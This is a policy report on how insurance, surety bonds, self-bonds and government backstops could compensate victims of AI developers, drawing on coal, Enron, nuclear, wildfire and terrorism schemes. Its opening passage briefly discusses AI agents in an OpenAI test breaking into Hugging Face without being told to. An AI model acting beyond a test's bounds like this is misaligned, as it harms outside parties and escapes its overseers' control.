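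| OpenAI's cyber or errors and omissions insurance | Hugging Face's financial losses, if OpenAI is liable | The agents were in a test, not serving a customer; an exclusion for deliberate hacking |
| OpenAI's general liability insurance | Injuries or physical damage | Data usually doesn't count as physical property; Verisk's CG 40 47 |
| OpenAI's specialised AI insurance | Harm caused by a model's errors | The model was not doing a job listed in the policy |

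Hugging Face's own cyber insurance looks like the most promising source of money. That insurer would not need to establish whether OpenAI was at fault before paying. A war exclusion should not apply, because the agents were not working for a government. After paying, the insurer could try to recover the money from OpenAI.

OpenAI's insurers would have more room to dispute a claim. They could use the reasoning in the Meta case to argue that OpenAI deliberately gave capable agents a hacking test. OpenAI could reply that the break-in was the unexpected event, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

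An exclusion for deliberate hacking normally applies to crimes by the insured company's own people, and courts have apparently not decided whether an AI agent counts as one of those people. If OpenAI's insurance application had described its test systems as isolated, the insurers might try to cancel the policy altogether. They could also dispute whether the agents' actions were one occurrence or many.

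Hugging Face may not need OpenAI's insurers to pay, because OpenAI probably has enough cash to cover the losses itself. A small start-up that had run the same test would depend much more on its insurer, and it might not survive a dispute as long as Merck's, which lasted more than six years.

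## Do surety bonds and company guarantees pay when they are called?

If a developer lies on its application, victims are usually safer with a surety bond than with insurance, because a surety generally still has to pay an honest beneficiary.

Bonds have worked best for small, well-defined jobs such as restoring a mine, and less well for large sums. Eleven sureties fought JPMorgan Chase for a year over about $1 billion of bonds and then settled for about 60 percent. West Virginia avoided collecting on one coal company's bonds because it feared that doing so would bankrupt the surety.

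### How a surety decides what to charge

A surety tries to pick firms that will never cause a claim. *Surety* (Greer, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2017) describes how the industry taught its underwriters to aim for a "zero loss ratio", meaning no losses. In practice, losses and the cost of handling them used up 40 percent of US surety premiums from 1995 to 2016, compared with 72 percent for a major class of liability insurance. Surety fees are too low to cover frequent defaults, so a surety can't simply accept a risky firm and charge it more.

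The process usually has four steps:

1. The surety studies whether the firm can keep its promise. For a coal mine, it looks at the firm's debts, sales contracts and past violations, and at whether the firm restores land as it digs, according to Early, Gorton and colleagues (2022), in *Reclamation Bonds*.
2. It charges a fee, typically 1 to 15 percent of the bond, according to Wall Street Prep's *Surety Bond*.
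3. If it has doubts, it asks for collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit. Other creditors cannot touch this collateral.
4. If the firm defaults, the surety pays, keeps the collateral and tries to recover the rest from the firm, usually in bankruptcy court.

A strong firm can therefore get a bond cheaply, while a weak one may have to put up much of the money itself.

Surety bonds and company guarantees suit mine restoration because engineers can estimate the cost and inspectors can see when the work is finished. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the injuries an AI model might cause, or say when the last victim will come forward.

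A failed coal company may leave behind polluted water that someone else has to treat indefinitely. The Interstate Mining Compact Commission, which represents state regulators, considers surety bonds better suited to shorter obligations with a clear end, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). West Virginia pays for water treatment at abandoned mines mainly through a tax on coal, and Pennsylvania lets mining companies pay into trust funds.

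Courts also read bonds more strictly than insurance policies. The beneficiary normally chooses the wording of a bond, so most courts hold the surety only to what the bond expressly promises, as Shahinian and Kantar explain in *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity*. Missing a deadline in the bond can defeat the whole claim. A government that required AI bonds would need to word them carefully.

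### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to guarantee that money will be available to restore the land they mine. Regulators held $10.2 billion of these guarantees in 2017, of which 76 percent were surety bonds and 12 percent were self-bonds. With a self-bond, the only guarantee is the company's own promise to pay. Companies liked self-bonds because they cost nothing, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'*.

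To qualify for self-bonding, a company needed a history of solvency and either a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth. State regulators had trouble enforcing this limit because they often didn't know what a company had promised in other states.

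Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. GAO cites a federal estimate that they had about $2 billion of self-bonds in total, while Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) gives $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016) quotes the head of the federal mining regulator as saying of self-bonds, "There is no money behind that promise."

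The three companies survived, and by October 2017 they had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. Regulators had little power in the meantime. In 2015 Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt before doing so. The state let it keep mining with no valid guarantee, reasoning that the company was more likely to pay for the clean-up if it kept operating. In return, Wyoming got a high-priority claim for $61 million, or 15 percent of the bond, in case the company liquidated. The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after Wyoming's order.

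West Virginia held about $244 million of Alpha's self-bonds, according to the West Virginia Legislature. The state announced a deal worth more than $300 million, but only $39 million of it was cash or letters of credit, according to Insurance Journal's *West Virginia, Alpha Natural Reach $300M Mine Cleanup Deal* (2016). Another $109 million was work that Alpha promised to pay for over the next ten years, so part of the deal still depended on Alpha staying in business.

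Anthropic's BB+ rating would fail the coal industry's rating test, but the company could probably qualify on net worth. Self-bonds are limited to 25 percent of tangible net worth, so a developer worth $100 billion by that measure could self-bond for $25 billion. But the test relies on past accounts, and a developer spending as fast as OpenAI could be much poorer by the time anyone called the bond.

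The closest comparison in coal for injured people is black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Some mining companies insured themselves for the benefits they owed to sick miners, and the government required little collateral from them. GAO lists three of these companies that went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016.

| Company | Collateral at bankruptcy | Benefits passed to a federal fund | People affected |
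|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million | 1,839 |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million | 993 |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million | 490 |

The collateral came to about three cents for each dollar of benefits. The miners had a federal fund to take over their claims, but victims of an AI developer would have no such fund unless Congress created one.

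Many states stopped accepting self-bonds after the coal bankruptcies but let some existing ones continue, according to Savage (2022). In 2018 GAO suggested that Congress end self-bonding altogether. The National Mining Association objected that this would put more of the burden on sureties, and West Virginia's experience suggests that this concern was reasonable.

### A bond that West Virginia was afraid to call

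Coal companies that abandoned mines forfeited more than 450 bonds and other guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cleanup cost in 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent. In the rest, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough. These figures exclude states such as West Virginia that deliberately set bonds below the expected cost and make up the difference from a shared fund.

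By March 2021, one insurer, Indemnity National, had written about $620 million of West Virginia's coal bonds, two-thirds of the total, according to the West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021). DeSmog's *Exposed* (2020) describes how large insurers had been leaving the coal business. Most of Indemnity's bonds were for companies with past or current financial trouble. Its customers could easily default together, as the home loans behind many insured bonds did in 2008.

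In March 2020 the mining company ERP Environmental Fund laid off all its workers and abandoned its mines. A surety, Indemnity, had written about $125 million of ERP's bonds. The state asked a court to put ERP under a receiver instead of calling the bonds, warning that calling them could bankrupt Indemnity and overwhelm the state's own clean-up fund. Indemnity agreed to provide $1 million for the receiver's first 90 days, according to Mining Connection.

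The state's fear appears reasonable given the auditor's figures. A surety can write a single federal bond worth up to 10 percent of the surety's capital without sharing the risk. Indemnity's limit was about $7.3 million, which implies capital of about $73 million. ERP's bonds alone exceeded that, although reinsurers may have carried part of the risk. The state still let Indemnity's coal bonds grow by about $170 million over the following year.

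The bonds were also much too small. West Virginia University's *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System* (2024) reports that the state requires $1,000 to $5,000 per acre, a range it set in 2001 and still used in 2024. The auditor estimated that bonds had covered about 10 percent of actual cleanup costs. On that basis, cleaning up ERP's remaining mines could cost $830 million, while the state fund held about $190 million. The state's estimate for ERP was lower, at more than $230 million.

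Some sureties have failed. A court found Amwest Surety insolvent in 2001, and West Virginia had to ask mining companies to replace their bonds before the old ones ended on July 6, according to Insurance Journal (2001). Alabama had collected $127,000 of $760,000 from another failed surety by May 2017, and Alaska had collected none of a $150,000 bond. In states that follow the NAIC's model law, no guaranty fund would make up the shortfall.

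### Oil wells with bonds from the 1950s

Oil and gas companies that drill on federal land must post bonds to pay for plugging their wells and restoring the land. The government set the minimum bond for all of a company's wells in one state at $25,000 in 1951 and the minimum for a single lease at $10,000 in 1960, and it didn't raise either for more than 60 years. To keep up with inflation, these minimums would have had to be about $198,000 and $66,000 by 2018, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas*.

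In 2018 the government held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well, slightly less than ten years earlier. GAO estimated that restoring a well cost $20,000 for a low-cost job and $145,000 for a high-cost one, Petroleum News reports. The average bond would therefore cover 1.5 to 11 percent of the work, so a company can save money by abandoning a well and forfeiting the bond.

In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management, which runs the programme, raised the minimums to $150,000 for a single-lease bond and $500,000 for a statewide bond. The new amounts applied to new leases from June 2024. Companies with existing leases had until June 2026 to increase their statewide bonds and until June 2027 to increase their single-lease bonds, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a group that campaigns against government waste.

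By July 2026, however, the Bureau had proposed returning to $10,000 and $25,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). That would put the minimums back where they were more than 60 years ago. A law requiring AI bonds could prevent this by linking the amount to inflation or to the developer's size, though a later government could still change the law.

### Enron's sureties paid about 60 percent

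The best-known dispute over large surety bonds began when the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Chase, later part of JPMorgan Chase, had been paying Enron in advance for oil and gas through an offshore company called Mahonia. Letters of credit originally guaranteed Enron's deliveries. In 1998 Enron asked to replace them with surety bonds, which were cheaper and left it more room to borrow from banks, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *JPMorgan Chase Case History* (2002).

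The bonds described the sureties' obligations as "absolute and unconditional", but the sureties refused to pay when Enron defaulted. They argued that the deals were really loans from Chase, because Enron had secretly arranged to buy back the same oil and gas. New York law did not allow these sureties to guarantee loans.

Judge Jed Rakoff let the sureties make this argument despite the bonds' wording. He reasoned that they had not given up the right to object to a fraud they could not have known about, according to a case summary in the International Chamber of Commerce's library. He also let the jury see emails in which a senior Chase banker wrote about "disguised loans".

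JPMorgan Chase and the sureties settled their Enron dispute on January 2, 2003, as the jury was about to begin deliberating. A verdict could have left the sureties owing either nothing or about $1.2 billion, including interest. They agreed to pay $654 million of the $1.09 billion claimed, according to Business Insurance's *Bank, insurers settle Enron surety dispute* (2003). They could pay up to $85 million of this by handing over their own claims against Enron, which the parties valued at 13 cents on the dollar. JPMorgan Chase (2003) expected to receive about 60 percent of its principal.

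Chase's credit department had already become wary of surety bonds and refused to accept more of them for its last deal of this kind with Enron, in September 2001, so Enron provided letters of credit. One was for $165 million from the German bank WestLB, which also refused to pay. In 2004 an English court ordered WestLB to pay the full amount, plus interest and costs, according to The Irish Times' *JP Morgan wins suit related to Enron deal*. In another case, New York courts enforced two Enron letters of credit, for $44 million and $13.5 million, without a trial, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's library.

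According to the summary of the surety case, insurers "dishonor now and litigate later", whereas banks pay first. WestLB is an obvious exception, and this criticism of insurers comes from an institute that specialises in letters of credit. But a bank normally has fewer grounds for refusing, because it must pay when it receives the right documents, whatever has gone wrong between the other parties. Even so, Barnes (2004) notes that the English court would have excused WestLB from paying if the court had found that Mahonia was part of a serious illegal scheme.

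The sureties' main defence depended on Chase's own conduct, so it would be much weaker against people injured by an AI model. It might work better against a government agency that held the bond for them. If the agency had known about an alarming safety test and not told the surety, the surety could try to use that to avoid paying.

### Which guarantee is most likely to pay?

The table ranks five guarantees of the same size by how likely the money is to be there after the firm fails.

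| Guarantee | Who pays after the firm fails | What can go wrong | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cash in trust | The trust, from money already set aside | Poor drafting lets other creditors claim it | It loses the use of the full amount but may earn interest |
| 2. Letter of credit | A bank | It expires, or the bank fails | An annual fee and less room to borrow |
| 3. Surety bond | An insurer | The surety disputes the claim or fails | An annual fee and often collateral |
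| 4. Parent guarantee | The parent company | The parent fails too | Little or no fee, but the parent takes on the risk |
| 5. Self-bond | The failed firm | There may be little left to collect | Nothing |

GAO's earlier work on environmental clean-up also rated the government's financial risk as low to moderate for surety bonds and relatively high for self-bonds.

The ranking of letters of credit and surety bonds is less certain. A bond from a large, diversified insurer could be safer than a letter of credit from a weak bank. Letters of credit also have end dates. An Australian court ruled that three of them, worth $150 million in total, had expired before the debts they supported fell due, according to *Letter of Credit Victory* (2015) by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that represented the bank. Coal bonds offer better protection here because a surety cannot cancel them for damage that has already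 happened. An AI guarantee would need a similar rule, since people might discover their injuries years later.

A parent company's guarantee can be worth more than its rank suggests if the parent is rich and earns its money from other businesses. A SpaceX guarantee would greatly benefit victims of an xAI model if SpaceX remained solvent. OpenAI and Anthropic have no rich parent to give one.

### A $1 billion guarantee for an AI developer

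Suppose a law requires a developer to guarantee $1 billion for victims. The developer can put the cash in a trust, where it earns 4 percent a year in government bonds, or buy a surety bond for an assumed fee of 2 percent a year. If the developer could earn 10 percent by investing in its own business, every $1 billion it sets aside costs it $60 million a year in lost profit. The surety's collateral also earns 4 percent.

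| Guarantee | Annual cost to the developer | Money from outside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in trust | $60 million | $0 |
| Bond with no collateral | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Bond with $500 million of collateral | $50 million | $500 million |
| Bond with $1 billion of collateral | $80 million | $0 |

On these assumptions, the bond is cheaper than cash only if the surety asks for less than about $667 million of collateral. Actual terms could be much worse. Surety One, a bond seller, quotes 10 percent a year for guarantees of debts above $1 million in its *Financial Guarantee Fact Sheet* (2016), and normally requires collateral for the full amount. On those terms, the bond would cost $160 million a year, and the surety would be promising little more than to hand over the developer's own money. A leading AI developer could probably negotiate a lower fee, but a surety would still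 worry about a disaster that both produced a huge claim and ruined the developer.

Money from outside the developer matters most if the developer still has plenty of cash when it fails. In the first section's worked example, victims were the only unsecured creditors. Moving $1 billion of the developer's cash into a trust would not have increased their total, but a new bond with no collateral could have added as much as ten cents on the dollar. A trust helps victims when the developer would otherwise have spent the cash, or when they would have had to share it with suppliers.

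A $1 billion bond would probably need several sureties. Eleven shared the Enron bonds, which were about the same size. A single surety that kept to the federal 10 percent limit would need $10 billion of capital.

The law would also have to say what event releases the money:

- **An unpaid court judgment.** This is easy to verify, and the surety pays only if the developer doesn't. But bankruptcy normally stops lawsuits, so victims might never get a judgment. The bond should also cover claims that a bankruptcy court approves.
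- **The developer's bankruptcy.** This releases the money sooner, but someone would have to hold it while a court or claims office decides who was injured and how much each person should get.
- **A disaster of a defined size.** This could pay even if the developer was solvent and not at fault. It would be closer to a catastrophe bond, a different instrument, than to a surety's usual promise.
- **A regulator's finding that the developer broke a safety rule.** This resembles coal regulation, but the developer could challenge the finding in court, and a breach does not show how much anyone lost.

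Surety bonds are best suited to covering unpaid judgments or approved claims, because the surety would be guaranteeing a specific debt. Some bond forms require the surety to perform before it disputes the claim, and a legislature could require the same of AI bonds. Sureties might then charge more or refuse to sell them.

If sureties won't guarantee injury claims at a reasonable price, a smaller bond could still pay for jobs that someone must do after a developer fails. These might include shutting down its models, keeping stolen copies from spreading, preserving records that victims need as evidence and running a claims office. Engineers and accountants could estimate much of that cost, as they do for mine cleanup. The bond would not compensate victims directly, but it would keep these jobs from using up money that could go to them.

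## How have industry pools and government backstops performed?

Some losses are too big for one company's insurer or surety to cover. In a few industries, governments have responded by making every company share the cost, promising public money, or both. Of the six schemes below, only Japan's has paid for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, and the government set up most of that scheme after the disaster.

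| Scheme | Who pays once ordinary insurance runs out | Largest test so far | What it has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson, US nuclear power | Owners of all large reactors | Three Mile Island, 1979 | About $71 million, all from ordinary insurance |
| Japan's nuclear compensation scheme | The state at first, then power companies and their customers | Fukushima, 2011 | More than ¥10 trillion |
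| California's Wildfire Fund | Power companies and their customers | Eaton fire, 2025 | $962 million for two earlier fires by the end of 2025; Eaton claims still arriving |
| Pool Re, British terrorism insurance | The pool's reserves, then the Treasury | IRA bombings in the 1990s | More than £600 million, none of it public money |
| US terrorism backstop | The federal government, then policyholders | None | Nothing |
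| US rocket launch indemnity | The federal government, if Congress votes the money | None | Nothing |

### How Price-Anderson works

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover a nuclear plant for no more than $60 million, and the threat of much larger claims was putting companies off nuclear power. The act added $500 million of government money and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. This account comes from *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, a report to Congress that consultants prepared for the nuclear regulator.

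In 1975 Congress began replacing the public money for large reactors with a retrospective assessment, a charge that every reactor owner pays after one of them has an accident. Each new reactor increased the total available. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, private insurance and the assessments together exceeded $560 million, and the federal promise to pay ended for reactors of that size.

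For an accident at a large reactor, the money now comes in this order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

1. The plant's own liability insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all large reactors share the next $15 billion equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. If that is not enough, a surcharge of up to 5 percent brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
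4. Congress decides whether to provide anything more.

The second layer includes 95 reactors. The United States had 94 licensed reactors in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and one closed reactor in California still takes part. A single pool of insurers sells all first-layer coverage. It charged an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

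Nobody has put the $15 billion aside, so victims would depend on reactor owners being able to pay after an accident. The second layer resembles the coal industry's self-bonds in that respect, but it spreads the debt across many reactors, most of which would presumably still be earning money.

Each reactor's payments also cannot exceed $24.7 million a year. If an accident caused $10 billion of harm, the first layer would pay $500 million and each reactor's owner would owe $100 million, which would take just over four years to collect. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that the yearly limit, which protects reactor owners, could delay payments to victims.

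Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal court must approve a plan for sharing the money before payments exceed 15 percent of the total, so early claimants cannot use it all up. Radiation can cause cancer many years later, and without this rule the money could run short before those victims claim, as it did at Manville's asbestos trust.

The nuclear exclusion in ordinary US insurance policies does much less harm to victims than an AI exclusion would, because Price-Anderson provides separate cover. Reactor owners have to accept liability for the whole accident, so victims don't need to work out whether a supplier's faulty valve was to blame. After a severe release of radiation (legally, an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence"), owners also give up most of their legal defences. Victims then have to prove that radiation made them ill, but not that anyone was careless.

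Congress has promised to act if damages exceed the cap, but it hasn't promised any particular amount. In 1975 it committed to take whatever action was necessary to protect the public, and in 1988 it made "full and prompt compensation" the goal. *Senate Report 109-99*, from 2005, describes this as a commitment to "thoroughly review" the accident and then take the necessary action. The law doesn't say where the money would come from. If an accident caused $50 billion in damage and Congress approved no money, victims would be left about $34 billion short and could not sue the reactor's owner for the difference.

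Reactors below 100 megawatts still have a version of the 1957 arrangement. Their operators need at most $74 million of private insurance, and the federal government covers damages above that up to $560 million. The government therefore still backs the operators with the least money. Owners of large reactors help pay for one another's accidents.

### What Three Mile Island tested

Price-Anderson's first layer of insurance paid out quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use. Some did, returning several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

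Other claims took much longer, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003, 24 years after the accident. Insurers settled a class action over economic losses. About 2,000 people claimed that radiation had made them ill, but the courts rejected their cases for lack of evidence. The regulator had decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so defendants did not have to waive their defences, but a waiver would not have helped people who could not show that radiation had caused their illness.

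The insurers paid about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million available. Arceneaux and colleagues divide this into $42 million of compensation and $29 million of expenses, so insurers spent 69 cents on expenses for every dollar that reached claimants. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million more. Liability insurance doesn't cover such cleanup, so the regulator now requires owners to carry separate insurance for cleaning up their own sites.

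Three Mile Island is still the most expensive accident in Price-Anderson's history. American nuclear insurers paid about $522 million in claims and expenses for all nuclear incidents from 1957 to 2018. No accident has reached the second layer, in which reactor owners would owe $158 million each, so there is no evidence on whether they would pay without disputing the charge, or how many of them could pay.

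### Fukushima and the limits of unlimited liability

When an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japanese law already made nuclear operators liable without proof of fault and without a cap. But the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to arrange only ¥120 billion to cover claims for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid that sum under a separate agreement.

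By 2022 TEPCO had paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times the required cover. Dollar estimates depend on what they include. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while Arceneaux and colleagues estimate total damage at more than $200 billion.

TEPCO could not have paid this alone. In 2011 the Japanese parliament created a public corporation to finance it, which works roughly as follows:

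1. The government gives the corporation special bonds, which the corporation can exchange for cash when TEPCO needs money.
2. The corporation passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims.
3. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies make yearly payments to the corporation, which returns the money to the government over several decades.

In 2012 the corporation also bought a majority of TEPCO's voting shares for ¥1 trillion. The state thus took control of TEPCO and kept it out of bankruptcy, in which tens of thousands of evacuees would have become creditors. Families began receiving provisional payments within weeks of the accident. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable for the disaster, so in the court's view the government had financed compensation it did not legally owe.

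The other nuclear companies did not cause the accident, but by May 2012 every reactor in Japan was offline, and most stayed offline for years. Price-Anderson's second layer would have the same weakness if the US government closed similar reactors after an accident, because their owners would lose income just as they had to pay their assessments. AI developers could face the same problem if a government suspended similar models at other companies after one developer's accident.

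A US accident like Fukushima would also exceed Price-Anderson's cap. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for releases from three reactors at one site by treating each reactor as a separate incident. That would cover about half of $90 billion in costs, or a quarter of $200 billion. If the releases counted as one incident, the limit would be $16.3 billion, less than a fifth of $90 billion.

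Other countries require much less. The Paris Convention, a treaty mainly among European countries, provides for at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Those minimums total €1.5 billion, about 2 percent of $90 billion. Austria, like Japan, sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026) lists required cover of only €406 million for nuclear installations there.

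### California's Wildfire Fund

California set up its Wildfire Fund in July 2019, while PG&E was in bankruptcy, to keep the next big fire from bankrupting another power company. A company whose equipment starts a fire usually settles victims' claims itself. It pays about the first $1 billion from its own insurance, and the fund reimburses it for the rest.

State regulators then decide whether the company acted prudently. If it didn't, it must repay the fund, but only up to 20 percent of its "rate base" for power lines and related equipment (the value on which regulators let it earn a profit), according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund. Victims get their money whatever the regulators decide. This protects them better than most liability insurance does, since an insurer that objects to its customer's conduct may refuse to pay.

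The California Wildfire Fund made its first payments for two fires linked to PG&E, the Kincade fire of 2019 and the Dixie fire of 2021, which led to about $3.5 billion of claims against the company. The fund began reimbursing PG&E in September 2024 and had paid $962 million by the end of 2025, according to budget slides from the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026).

The Eaton fire was much worse. It started near Southern California Edison equipment on January 7, 2025, killed at least 17 people and destroyed about 9,400 buildings. That September, the fund's administrator decided that Edison qualified for reimbursement, according to E&E News' *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs*.

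The fund had $14.4 billion in assets at the end of March 2026. Its managers estimate that it can pay about $21 billion in Eaton claims, because it can also use money it has yet to collect. Electricity customers contributed $925 million in 2025 and the power companies contributed $300 million. At that rate, and ignoring investment income, the remaining $6.6 billion would take more than five years to collect. The managers have therefore been preparing to borrow in case claims come in faster than contributions.

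Nobody knows whether the fund's $21 billion will be enough. Its chief financial officer warned in May 2026 that the Eaton fire could "fully deplete" it, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026). In July, Edison still couldn't estimate even the low end of its liability, according to MarketBeat's *Edison International (NYSE:EIX) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.36 EPS*.

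Home insurers are among the biggest claimants. After paying their customers, they can try to recover the money from Edison, and so from the fund. Insured losses are up to $15.2 billion, according to state documents cited in Particle.news' *Insured Eaton Fire Claims Could Exhaust California's $21 Billion Wildfire Fund*, a summary of news reports. Two insurers settled for an average of 55 cents on the dollar. If all insurers settled at that rate, the fund would pay them about $8.4 billion of its $21 billion, leaving $12.6 billion for deaths, injuries, uninsured property and public agencies.

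Edison opened its own compensation programme in October 2025 and promised to respond to each claim within 90 days. People can reject its offer and sue instead.

| Date in 2026 | Claims submitted | Total offered | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 4 | 2,120 | $138 million | 36 payments; total not reported |
| April 21 | 3,200 | $475 million | More than $95 million |
| October 30 | More than 5,550 | About $1.1 billion | More than $625 million |

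T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026) reports Edison's October figures. Claimants had accepted nearly 80 percent of offers and declined about 2 percent, and the average payment was about $140,000. Payments started sooner than in the PG&E case, where they began more than two years after the last fire. But the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the offers are generous, because some families may have accepted out of an immediate need for money.

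Under a May 2026 agreement with Edison, the fund can also advance money for settlements it has approved, so Edison doesn't have to borrow at a higher cost. The fund expected this to save electricity customers $20 million to $40 million a year and encourage Edison to settle early.

### A top-up that Eaton victims cannot use

In September 2025 California passed a law creating a second account of up to $18 billion. It covers only fires that started after September 19, 2025, which excludes the Eaton fire. If Eaton claims exceed $21 billion, Edison can raise electricity prices to cover the difference, according to HeySoCal's *Edison makes 1st payment in Eaton Fire compensation program*.

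The new account was still largely a plan in August 2026, when the fund's managers briefed the council on how and when to start funding it. If another power company causes a huge fire soon, compensation for the victims may depend on how quickly the state can borrow.

California also has to decide who should pay in the long run. A study required by the 2025 law suggested a permanent fund, a state insurance programme for power companies and a "fast-pay" service for survivors. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed shifting some of the power companies' costs to insurers and survivors, but dropped the idea in August 2026 after both groups and many lawmakers objected, as Kuang and Sumagaysay report in *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan* (2026).

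Power companies passed on $488 million of wildfire costs to customers in 2019 and nearly $9 billion in 2024, according to a Stanford report that Homeland Security News Wire's *California Wildfire Explained* summarises. Much of that money pays for preventing fires rather than for compensation, but even a Californian who lives nowhere near a fire contributes to the Wildfire Fund through every electricity bill and has no practical way to refuse. AI developers couldn't pass on costs so easily because their customers can leave.

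### Terrorism insurance in the United States and Britain

After September 11, 2001, terrorism insurance became so hard to find that some construction stopped and aircraft could not fly, as Trout and colleagues describe. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring insurers back. They must offer commercial customers terrorism cover, and in return the government shares their largest losses. The present rules have five main steps:

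1. The Treasury secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism.
2. The government pays only if the industry's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year.
3. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance covered.
4. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that amount, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent.
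5. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their share owe any more.

An insurer that collected $5 billion in premiums and faced $3 billion of claims from a certified attack would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, or $1.4 billion in total. The government would pay the other $1.6 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this help, but after all but the largest attacks, the Treasury must recover what it paid, plus 40 percent, through a surcharge on commercial policies.

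The Treasury has never certified an attack under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and injured hundreds. The act has kept terrorism insurance on sale, but nobody has seen how fast the government would certify an attack or pay. Congress last renewed the programme in 2019, through the end of 2027.

Federal money under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act reaches only people with a valid claim on an insurance policy, and only if the loss was caused by someone trying to coerce the public or the government. A terrorist attack on a power grid using an AI model might qualify, but a blackout that the model caused by mistake would not. The act also excludes professional liability insurance and surety bonds, so it would not support some of the cover that an AI developer is most likely to buy.

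Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after an IRA bomb in the City of London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. Insurers own the pool and pay it premiums. If its money runs out, the Treasury lends it as much as it needs, and the pool repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee.

Pool Re has paid more than £600 million, mostly for bombings in London and Manchester in the 1990s, and has never used the guarantee. It has built up several billion pounds of reserves. But Pool Re mainly insures commercial property and lost income, so its record, like that of the September 11 insurers, is weaker evidence about compensation for injured people.

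### Rocket launches

The US arrangement for rocket launches is closer to the problem of AI liability because it covers harm to outsiders. Since 1988, a company that wants a launch licence has had to insure against injuring people or damaging property on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the required cover for each launch, up to $500 million, at a loss that has no more than a one in 10 million chance of being exceeded.

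If damages exceed the required insurance, the government can pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today, but only after Congress votes for the money. The launch company is liable for any damages beyond that, whereas a reactor owner owes nothing above Price-Anderson's cap. Victims of an enormous accident could therefore recover more from a rich launch company than from a rich reactor owner.

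No accident has reached the government's layer, so Congress has never had to vote. The method for setting the amount of insurance would also be hard to apply to AI, because it depends on knowing where a rocket will fly, how much fuel it carries and how many people live below.

### Do these schemes subsidise dangerous industries?

Critics of Price-Anderson say it makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that it gives victims a reliable source of money, probably sooner than ordinary lawsuits would. Both can be right. Victims of a $10 billion accident are almost certainly better off with the scheme, because a single plant's owner might not have that much, but victims of a $100 billion accident would need Congress to help.

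Who pays for the subsidy depends on whether the scheme provides public money or only limits liability. The terrorism backstop puts taxpayers' money at risk. Price-Anderson has guaranteed no public money for large reactors since 1982, so victims bear any accident costs above the cap unless Congress chooses to pay.

A liability cap costs victims most when the company is rich. If a reactor owner has only $5 billion, a $16.3 billion cap doesn't reduce what victims can collect from it. If the same cap applied to Anthropic and its model caused $100 billion of harm, the company could keep up to $83.7 billion that it might otherwise have paid from the cash and investments it held in June 2026. Copying Price-Anderson's cap for the largest AI developers would therefore be a bad deal for victims unless other companies or the government added a lot of money.

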